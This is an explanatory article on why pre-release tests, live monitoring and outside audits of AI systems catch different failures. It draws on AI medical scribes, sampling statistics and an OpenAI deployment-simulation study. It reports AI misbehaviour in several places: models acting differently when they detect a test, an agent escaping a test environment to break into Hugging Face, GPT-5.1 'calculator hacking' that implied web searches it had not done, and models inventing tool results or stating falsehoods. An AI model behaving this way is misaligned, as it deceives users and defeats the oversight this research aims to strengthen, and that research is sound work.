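# Why pre-deployment testing, post-deployment monitoring and outsider audits each catch different AI failures

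## The three checks and why they might see different things

AI systems can invent facts, treat one group of people worse than another, or carry out instructions they should refuse. Three checks can find such failures: developers and buyers test a system before its release, the organisation that runs it monitors it in use, and outsiders who neither built nor run it audit it. A company or regulator could choose the cheapest check and do it well if all three found the same failures, but if each finds some that the others miss, dropping any one leaves those failures undetected.

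### One product from three positions

AI scribes are a convenient example because many people have come across one at the doctor's. The scribe records a consultation, and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, drafts the medical note from the conversation. More than 40% of Australian doctors use one, according to a Digital Rights Watch report cited in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026). *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that England has 27 such products in use.

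Before Ontario approved AI scribes for its health-care providers to buy, the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals judge the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the results for the 20 approved products. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine produced notes containing fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings. The testers could compare every product on identical input with a known right answer, which nobody can do in a real clinic. However, the test involved no real patients, no hurried doctor correcting the draft, and no treatment based on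 it.

The operator, the organisation that runs a system for its users, is in roughly the opposite position. A scribe vendor, or a clinic that buys from one, can follow large numbers of real visits and see how long doctors spend on notes and how much they rewrite. Studies in clinics can also detect effects that no recording contains. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports that Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking in outpatient visits, and that some measures of physician burnout improved but both products made clinically significant errors. However, an operator often doesn't know what the correct note would be. Unless someone goes back to the conversation, a wrong note that a busy doctor accepts looks the same in the logs as a correct one. Ontario did not require doctors to sign off that they had checked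 the notes.

Patients know what they said, so they can notice errors in an AI scribe's notes that others miss. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 patients' stories, several of them about errors that the patient had noticed and the health professional had not. One patient caught a misdiagnosis in a summary because they worked in health care. The stories were self-selected, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, and Healthwatch England adds that it remains unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. In its poll of 4,039 adults, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were comfortable with one when discussing domestic abuse. This suggests another kind of failure, in which a patient withholds information because a scribe is present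 and the note accurately records an incomplete conversation.

Outsiders can also count errors systematically. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes that three deployed scribes wrote from 142 consultations, and a panel confirmed 618 faults, amounting to roughly 265 distinct errors. The testers were not given a version number for any of the three products, so they could date their results but not tie them to a particular release. This makes it hard for anyone to check later whether a vendor has fixed the problem.

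### When the check happens and who makes it

The three checks differ in when they take place and who carries them out. Pre-deployment testing takes place before release, and the developer usually runs it. Post-deployment monitoring takes place while real users are using the system, and is done by the operator, who holds the production traffic (the record of requests and responses). An outsider audit can take place before or after release, and is done by a party that neither developed nor operates the system.

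The categories overlap. A government institute that tests an unreleased model at the developer's invitation is doing both a pre-deployment test and an outsider audit. Such a test relies on access that the developer grants, whereas a field audit examines a system in use without the operator's help. Ontario's test is also hard to classify, because the buyer set the task and judged the notes, but the vendors ran the software themselves, out of the evaluators' sight.

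"Audit" also has a stricter sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should mean a systematic examination, against standards, by a qualified third party with deep access to non-public information, which would exclude a journalist with a list of test questions. The broader sense is more useful for comparing what examiners in different positions can see, but the stricter one shows why it matters who the examiner is. The paper notes that a company assessing itself has inside knowledge but also a conflict of interest, while a third party may avoid the conflict but lack the knowledge.

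What counts as a failure can depend on who examines the system. A workable definition is any behaviour or effect of a system that its operator, its users or the people it affects have good reason to want prevented, but those groups can disagree. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score implies the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) concludes from this case that two audits can reach opposite verdicts from the same data if nobody has settled the criterion first. Some apparent differences between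 checks will come from using different criteria, and more testing will not remove them.

"Before" and "after" deployment also need careful definition, because release comes in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment, where a developer's own staff use a system, from external deployment to private customers or to the public. A new model may pass through all three stages or stop at one of them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might keep certain dangerous systems in-house, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers. Logs of staff use are therefore monitoring data, because the system is already deployed internally, but they are also evidence gathered before public release.

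Developers keep fine-tuning the model and changing the software around it after general release, so an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", as Brundage and colleagues warn. Participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, made the same point about Ontario's scribes, noting that the results describe the tools as they were in summer 2025. A test can also affect the outside world before release. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

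### What each party can reach

Examiners also differ in their level of access, which researchers usually sort into three categories. With black-box access, an examiner sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as documents, logs or the model's written reasoning. White-box access extends to the model's training data and its weights (the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour).

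Papers differ on what counts as grey-box access, the level between black-box and white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating incidents, it means access to the deployment records (logs, standing instructions to the model, and traces of the tools it used). A business that runs another company's model typically has this access, as would a scribe vendor building on someone else's language model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for a limited view into the model itself, including some of its internal activity and the probabilities it assigns to words. An auditor could have extensive access of one kind and none of the other, so readers learn little about what an auditor could examine from the term "grey-box access" alone.

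Vadlamani and colleagues list which examiners usually have which level:

| Examiner | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal teams | White-box | Examine training data and pipelines; attack the system to find weaknesses |
| Trusted third-party auditors | Grey-box | Review documentation and test methods; run tests under controlled access |
| Regulators and government agencies | Grey-box or white-box | Check compliance with safety, privacy and consumer rules; review logs |
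| Outside researchers and civil society | Black-box | Probe a deployed system for bias and unsafe responses |
| Users | Black-box | Report unexpected failures met in everyday use |

These are tendencies, and the entry for regulators seems to overstate their access. *AI Forensics* gives an outside regulator, called in after an incident, as its standard example of black-box access, since anything deeper requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. How much access a regulator gets presumably depends on its legal powers.

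The levels in the table measure how far an examiner can look into the AI system, not how much the examiner knows about the world in which it operates. The internal team can look furthest into the system but doesn't see everything that users see. As Vadlamani and colleagues put it, "No single actor has complete visibility". A patient who remembers a consultation knows more about what happened in it than an engineer who has the weights.

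### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that the three checks find different failures has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that each check, as people carry it out today, misses failures that another check finds, though more money, time or skill might close the gap. The strong form is that some failures cannot be seen from a given check's position, however hard the examiner looks.

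The weak claim has wide support. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They give three reasons: many benchmarks (standardised tests) do not measure what they claim to measure, good scores are a poor guide to behaviour in real use, and no tester can anticipate every way a system might fail in future.

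The strong claim is harder to establish, because an examiner who finds nothing may not have tried hard enough. Testing it requires an experiment that varies effort and position separately. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran one in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, with position defined as access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit other models, and varied how deep a probe's access to the target model went, how many queries it had, and how large it was. For every combination, they kept the best score that any probe design achieved. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If extra queries never make up for missing access, position limits what the auditor can find.

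The answer depended on the failure. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics $x$, and $a$ marks the group. A model that recommends 60% of one group for a loan and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Across 1,650 small classifiers, the amount of data and the size of the probe mattered more than access. That makes sense, because an outside auditor can measure the gap by collecting enough outputs.

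Access was decisive in another task, catching a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This may be because the substituted answer is a real answer from the same model, so it may not look wrong until the auditor can compare it with the model's internal computation. Access had an intermediate effect on detecting lies by large language models. Access to one hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's computation) helped a great deal, and deeper access added little. When the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, more access did not always help, but using a larger probe still did.

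So the strong claim looks wrong for one kind of failure and roughly right for another. However, the classifiers in the fairness and cheating tasks were tiny, with only five input features in the fairness case. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a probe's best score is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, so consistent failure from outside does not prove that success from outside is impossible. The experiment also does not address timing, and a tester cannot observe future users, however many queries they run.

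### Five reasons for a miss

It helps, then, to ask why a particular check missed a particular failure. There are five main possibilities.

1. The failure does not exist yet. Microsoft's Tay chatbot met uses after its launch in 2016 that its makers had not intended.
2. Nobody sampled it. Two simulated recordings cannot cover every accent in which Ontario's patients speak.
3. The system behaves differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.
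4. The evidence lies elsewhere. Patients may hide drug use or domestic abuse when they know an AI is recording, as the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes, and the note will not show it.
5. The observer has no reason to look. Supply Ontario gave accuracy 4% of the marks and set no pass mark for it, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

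Poor sampling supports only the weak claim, at least in principle, because a larger and better-chosen sample would fix it. A failure that does not exist yet supports the strong claim, because a tester can guess at it but cannot observe it. Evidence that lies outside the places an examiner looks also supports the strong claim, but only until the examiner looks there. The vendor's engineers could study their logs for years without learning what a patient decided not to mention, but one conversation with the patient might reveal it.

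An observer with no motive to look for a failure could in theory find it with enough effort, but will not make that effort. Bengio and colleagues argue that this lack of motive comes partly from the market, since many of the harms from AI fall on third parties rather than on the developer. The remedy is to give the same observer a new incentive or to use a different observer.

Systems that behave differently under test are the most contested of the five. If testers can make a test indistinguishable from live use, they can solve the problem with enough skill and money. But if a capable language model can always distinguish the two, an ability known as evaluation awareness, then some of its behaviour won't appear in any test before release, and only people monitoring live use could observe it.

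## Why rare and uneven failures escape any single check, in theory

Of those five reasons, poor sampling is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a chatbot fails in a share $p$ of its conversations (the failure's prevalence). A randomly chosen conversation then goes well with probability $1-p$. If conversations are independent of one another, $n$ of them all go well with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

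$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs in 1 in 20,000 conversations, a developer who runs 1,000 test prompts has only about a 5% chance of seeing it before release, and would need roughly 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the released chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, the same failure occurs about 500 times daily.

The formula can also be solved for $p$ to find which failure rates a clean test rules out. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the prevalence at which a tester would miss the failure only one time in twenty. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, and $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the prevalence after $n$ trials with no failures. After 1,000 clean prompts the bound is 0.3%, which would allow up to 30,000 failures a day across 10 million daily conversations.

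Measuring how often a failure occurs takes far more trials than seeing it once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a tester needs about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. So a developer who tries each prompt only once can miss a failure even when the test set contains a prompt that can trigger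 it.

### Oversampling the risky cases

Testers can do better than drawing prompts at random if they suspect that a failure happens mostly in one kind of conversation. They can test that kind far more often than it occurs in live use, then adjust their estimate of the overall failure rate to account for the oversampling.

Suppose the 1-in-20,000 failure occurs only in conversations about medication, which make up 1% of live use. Within that topic its rate is 1 in 200. A developer who spends all 1,000 prompts on medication should see about five failures, and has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. Multiplying the observed rate of 5 in 1,000 by the topic's 1% share recovers the true prevalence of 1 in 20,000. The general method, importance sampling, gives each test input a weight and averages the weighted failures:

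$$\hat{p} = \frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \cdots + w_n f_n}{n}$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the system fails on input $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is that input's probability in live use divided by its probability in the test.

The method is useful when failures cluster, and Kim and colleagues found that they do. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each, then checked which versions three language models got wrong. On one problem about juggling balls, roughly 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. An algorithm that learned to concentrate on such values needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. It also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would have scored as equal. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate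 had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

However, every input that can cause a failure must have some chance of being tested. A developer who tests only conversations about medication learns nothing about the same failure in conversations about tax. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing in some ordinary sampling, but any one test may still miss a failure that has only a tiny chance of being selected. They also had the right answer to each problem and a complete list of possible inputs, which a developer of a general chatbot does not have. They left out combinations of model and problem on which failures were too rare to observe.

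Angell and colleagues oversample harmful answers instead of risky questions. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, collect that version's answers, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. The resulting estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires a reliable automated judge of what counts as harmful and access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors lack. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They use its internal representations to identify half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the failure, and periodically shift effort towards them.

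All these methods work by producing more failures, which is a drawback if the failures are severe. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that inducing many severe failures could be dangerous even during evaluation. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a cybersecurity test, makes this danger less hypothetical.

### Forecasting from near misses

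A developer may be able to forecast a rare failure without observing it, by measuring how likely each test prompt was to cause it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this likelihood, $q$, the elicitation probability. A prompt with $q = 0.001$ will probably look safe when a tester tries it once, but it is a thousand times more likely to cause the failure than one with $q = 0.000001$.

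The forecast takes three steps. The tester first converts each prompt's $q$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log q)$, which spreads very small probabilities out along a line. Next comes a plot of the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$, against the score itself. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that the upper end of this plot is nearly straight:

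$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The tester then fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. In a deployment of $n$ prompts, the worst prompt should score about $-(\log n + b)/a$, the score at which $S = 1/n$.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

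This is a strong result, but the simulated deployment was at most a thousand times larger than the test, and its prompts came from the same generator as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say that they studied a change in the number of queries, not in their kind. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, as an easily computed stand-in for all the ways a model could give the same information.

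Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes that the plot stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst results in live use. They checked the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, forecasting the risk that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts as the test and 2,050 as the deployment, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They drew both sets at random from the same collection, so a change in users cannot explain the error.

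A better forecasting formula may not help, because a model's scores on common prompts may carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst results follow the line. In two artificial settings, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

Developers can also make the test set more representative. One way is deployment simulation, which replays recent real conversations using an unreleased model. Jones and colleagues suggest also running their forecast during live use, so that an operator could see the highest elicitation probability rising and act before the failure happens.

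### When two checks share a blind spot

Larger and better-designed samples help catch failures that are rare but otherwise ordinary. Other failures are uneven, meaning that one check finds them easily and another rarely does. How much a second check adds then depends on which failures it tends to miss as well as how many it finds.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked this out for safety-critical software. Let $m_1(i)$ be the probability that one check misses failure $i$, and $m_2(i)$ the probability that another check misses it. For any particular failure, assume that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. The chance that both miss it is then $m_1(i)\,m_2(i)$. Averaging over all failures gives

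$$P(\text{both miss}) = \overline{m}_1\,\overline{m}_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

The bars mark average miss rates. The covariance is positive if failures that are hard for one check to catch tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other.

Suppose failures come in two equally common types, A and B, and each check alone misses half of all failures. Someone who multiplied the two averages would expect both checks to miss 25%. The true figure can be far from that:

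| Case | Miss rates of the first check | Miss rates of the second check | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite strengths | 10% of A, 90% of B | 90% of A, 10% of B | 9% |
| Same weakness | 10% of A, 90% of B | 10% of A, 90% of B | 41% |
| No strengths or weaknesses | 50% of A, 50% of B | 50% of A, 50% of B | 25% |

If the two checks have opposite strengths, together they miss $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$ of each type. If they share a weakness, they miss 1% of type A and 81% of type B, an average of 41%. An organisation that knew only that each check catches half of all failures could not tell which case it was in.

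Repeating a check is equivalent to adding a second one with exactly the same weaknesses. The covariance then becomes the variance of the check's own miss rate, which cannot be negative, so repeating a check never does better than if the two rounds missed failures independently, and it nearly always does worse. This is because a failure that survived one round of testing is probably hard for that kind of testing to catch.

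Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two rounds of either check would be equally effective, one round of each is better, provided the checks differ at all. This holds even when the covariance is positive. But if one check is much stronger, running it twice can work better than combining it with the weaker one.

The same mathematics applies when some failures matter more than others. Weighting each failure by how often it occurs in use makes the result describe reliability rather than the number of flaws. A check can find many flaws and barely improve a system if those flaws almost never affect anyone.

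### What happened when programmers tried it

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers had planted eight faults in each of two programs. They asked some computer science students to look for the faults by reading the code and others to look by running tests; 27 code checkers and 36 testers entered the analysis. The model then gives the share of faults that different pairs would be expected to miss:

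| Who looks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if miss rates were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The best pair for both programs was one tester and one code checker, although code checkers outperformed testers on average. In the second program, the two methods were better at finding different faults, and the pair did better than independence would predict. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of code checkers missed one fault, while 81% of code checkers but only 28% of testers missed another. In the first program, the covariance between the methods' miss rates was slightly positive, so the pair did slightly worse than independence would predict. The samples are small, with 16 faults in all. The students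 did not work in pairs, and the figures for pairs come from combining individual miss rates, so the experiment measures the covariance but does not test the assumption that checks miss any given fault independently.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for 34 faults in four small programs. Each participant used three methods: reading the code, functional testing (running the program on inputs chosen from its specification), and structural testing (choosing inputs so that every statement in the code runs at least once). Reading the code caught more of the interface faults, which arise where parts of a program connect, while functional testing caught more of the control faults, which send the program down the wrong path.

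When a program contained faults of omission, where the programmer had left something out, 44% of the structural testers found none of them. Running every existing statement gives a tester no reason to try an input that a missing statement should have handled, so more testing of the same kind would not have helped much.

The professionals thought functional testing was the most effective method, but they found more faults by reading code. When they used functional testing, their estimates of the share of faults they had found were unrelated to the actual share. People who ran the programs noticed only about 70% of the faults visible in the output.

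One group of students did equally well with all three methods, so the overall ranking did not hold across groups. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) repeated the comparison with 47 students and found the methods broadly similar in effectiveness when used alone. The best method depended on the program and its faults, but combinations were consistently much more effective.

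These experiments support the weak claim that each check misses failures another finds. They are relevant to differences in access, because code readers examined a program's code while functional testers examined its behaviour from the outside. None of them compared testing before release with monitoring real use afterwards, and they used ordinary programs of a kind that gives the same output each time for the same input.

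### Estimating what both checks missed

Two checks can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, works on the lists of flaws from two checks.

Suppose one check finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. The second check found a quarter of the flaws on the first list. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, its 30 are a quarter of the total, which is therefore 120. The two lists contain $40 + 30 - 10 = 60$ distinct flaws, so an estimated 60 remain unfound. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws with $k$ in common, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2 / k$.

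The calculation assumes that flaws on the first list are no easier or harder for the second check than any others. This is the assumption of zero covariance again. The two extreme cases from before show how badly the estimate can go wrong. Take 100 real flaws, half of each type, with each check finding 50:

| Case | On both lists | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
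|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| Opposite strengths | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

If the two checks specialise in different flaws, their lists barely overlap and the estimate of total flaws is too high. If both find the same flaws easy to detect, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. A large overlap between a developer's tests and an outsider's audit is therefore weak evidence that the two have found nearly everything, unless there is separate reason to think they have different blind spots. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither check can detect.

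For AI systems, deciding when two reports describe the same flaw is also a practical problem. The scribe audit described earlier counted more than twice as many faults as distinct errors, and someone who grouped reports differently would get a different overlap and total.

### Where AI systems break the assumptions

These calculations treat the system as fixed while people examine it. As Vadlamani and colleagues point out, the inputs to a deployed AI system drift, users change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and feedback between the two can amplify a bias. A bound from the rule of three therefore applies only to the version and kinds of input tested. If a developer fixes some flaws between the first check and the second, the overlap shrinks and capture–recapture overestimates the total. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors continuously estimate the risk that a system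 is breaking a stated rule, and state the uncertainty, instead of issuing a single verdict.

Live prompts are not independent draws either, because a user who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request until one comes. Angell and colleagues generated 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst paraphrase. Once somebody finds and shares such a wording, the failure can become more common in live use overnight, with no change to the model.

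The formulas also assume that anyone who meets a failure recognises it. An operator may be unable to pick the opening example's 500 daily cases out of 10 million conversations, or may find them only among a much larger number of false alarms. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that an available but unused measurement would catch from failures that nothing computed from the available signals could reveal. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger about a refund policy that did not exist, a failure that a comparison with the airline's real policies could have caught. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% had set off no alert. The sample is small, one person assembled it, and it includes only incidents that eventually came to light, so it can't show how common silent failures are.

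Different checks can miss the same failure for the same reason. If a developer uses one AI judge to score both its tests and its live traffic, any failure the judge cannot detect will escape both, however many conversations each covers. In the terms of Littlewood and colleagues, the shared judge raises the covariance. Outsiders who license the same judge would miss the same failures.

A system that behaves differently when tested causes a more basic problem. Developers have long tuned products to tests. Vadlamani and colleagues, for example, recall a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on a software benchmark called CaffeineMark. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a language model recognises a share $r$ of test prompts as tests and behaves well on all of those. Testers then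 see the failure at a rate of $p(1-r)$ instead of its prevalence $p$. With $r = 0.9$, a prevalence of 1 in 20,000 looks like 1 in 200,000. Testers can still find the failure, but they need ten times as many prompts for the same chance of seeing it. With $r = 1$, they never see it, however many prompts they use.

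## Experiments on how well tests before release predict live behaviour

A developer can check how far such problems distort its tests by forecasting how often a new model will fail, releasing it, and comparing the forecast with the failure rate in production traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this for several of the models behind ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

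Deployment simulation uses a random sample of real conversations, which should reduce three weaknesses of ordinary tests. Test sets leave out many of the things people do with a chatbot. Their prompts are often deliberately hard, so the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in live use. Models also often recognise the prompts as tests.

### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

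1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has recorded before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading procedure for each kind, and counts how many replies fail. If 30 of 100,000 replies contain hate speech, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
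5. After release, the developer applies the same grading procedures to production traffic and reports how close the forecasts came.

Each simulated conversation stops after one new reply, so no user reacts to what the new model wrote. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. Software removed identifying details, and the sample included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, OpenAI's own staff, software developers who connect to the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts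 would therefore miss a failure that arises mainly when people upload documents.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, help with self-harm, or encouragement of emotional dependence. Eight concern misleading or unhelpful behaviour, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The last measures how often a model's reasoning mentions that the model is being tested. Another copy of a GPT-5 model graded every reply.

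### How the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last. The other uses what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, real prompts that made earlier models fail. The researchers used past releases to convert scores on these prompts into expected live rates. The prompts exist for only nine of the categories.

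Before examining GPT-5.4's live results, they registered three hypotheses:

- Deployment simulation would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates.
- It would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of live traffic.

Deployment simulation's clearest success was in predicting whether a failure would become more or less common from one release to the next. Both methods applied in only 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all tracked categories, including those without Challenging Prompts, deployment simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

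The details suggest why hard prompts mislead. Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to those prompts, so the test could not detect a change, although the live rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In the same release, the share of unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A model can evidently get worse at requests that earlier models handled badly while getting better at the ones people usually make. When the researchers included small changes as well, the gap between the methods narrowed to 20 correct predictions out of 27 against 16.

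Deployment simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It came closer to GPT-5.4's live rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$). The score for each category was

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ is the number of failures observed in $N$ live replies. A forecast scores badly if it made the observed count look improbable. Large misses on common failures add most to the average, so a few categories dominated the result. Five of the forecasts show the range, in failures per 100,000 replies:

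| Failure | GPT-5.2 live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what the model's reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have missed this increase. But the simulation also predicted a large fall in false statements of fact, and the rate actually rose. The simulation's prediction was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. The simulation therefore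 helps most where a new model behaves differently from the last, but a developer cannot know beforehand which categories those will be.

Deployment simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, coming closer in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmation because of how the forecasts changed. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, and both corrections favoured the simpler methods. The original March forecasts, the only ones made wholly before release, gave $p = 0.13$.

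The third hypothesis held, as an audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The threshold of 0.003% is higher than the rule of three would give for 700,000 conversations, because the researchers assumed that the audit needed ten examples to detect a new pattern. They also assumed that it would always detect a pattern with that many examples, which is hard to verify.

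### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Across the four releases, the researchers knew of only one significant new form of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user could easily conclude that a web source supported the answer.

Williams and colleagues later found this behaviour when they ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release without anyone having thought to test for it, which is an important advantage over a fixed list of test questions. But this is one case, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result shows little about how well the audit would find rarer behaviours.

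The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

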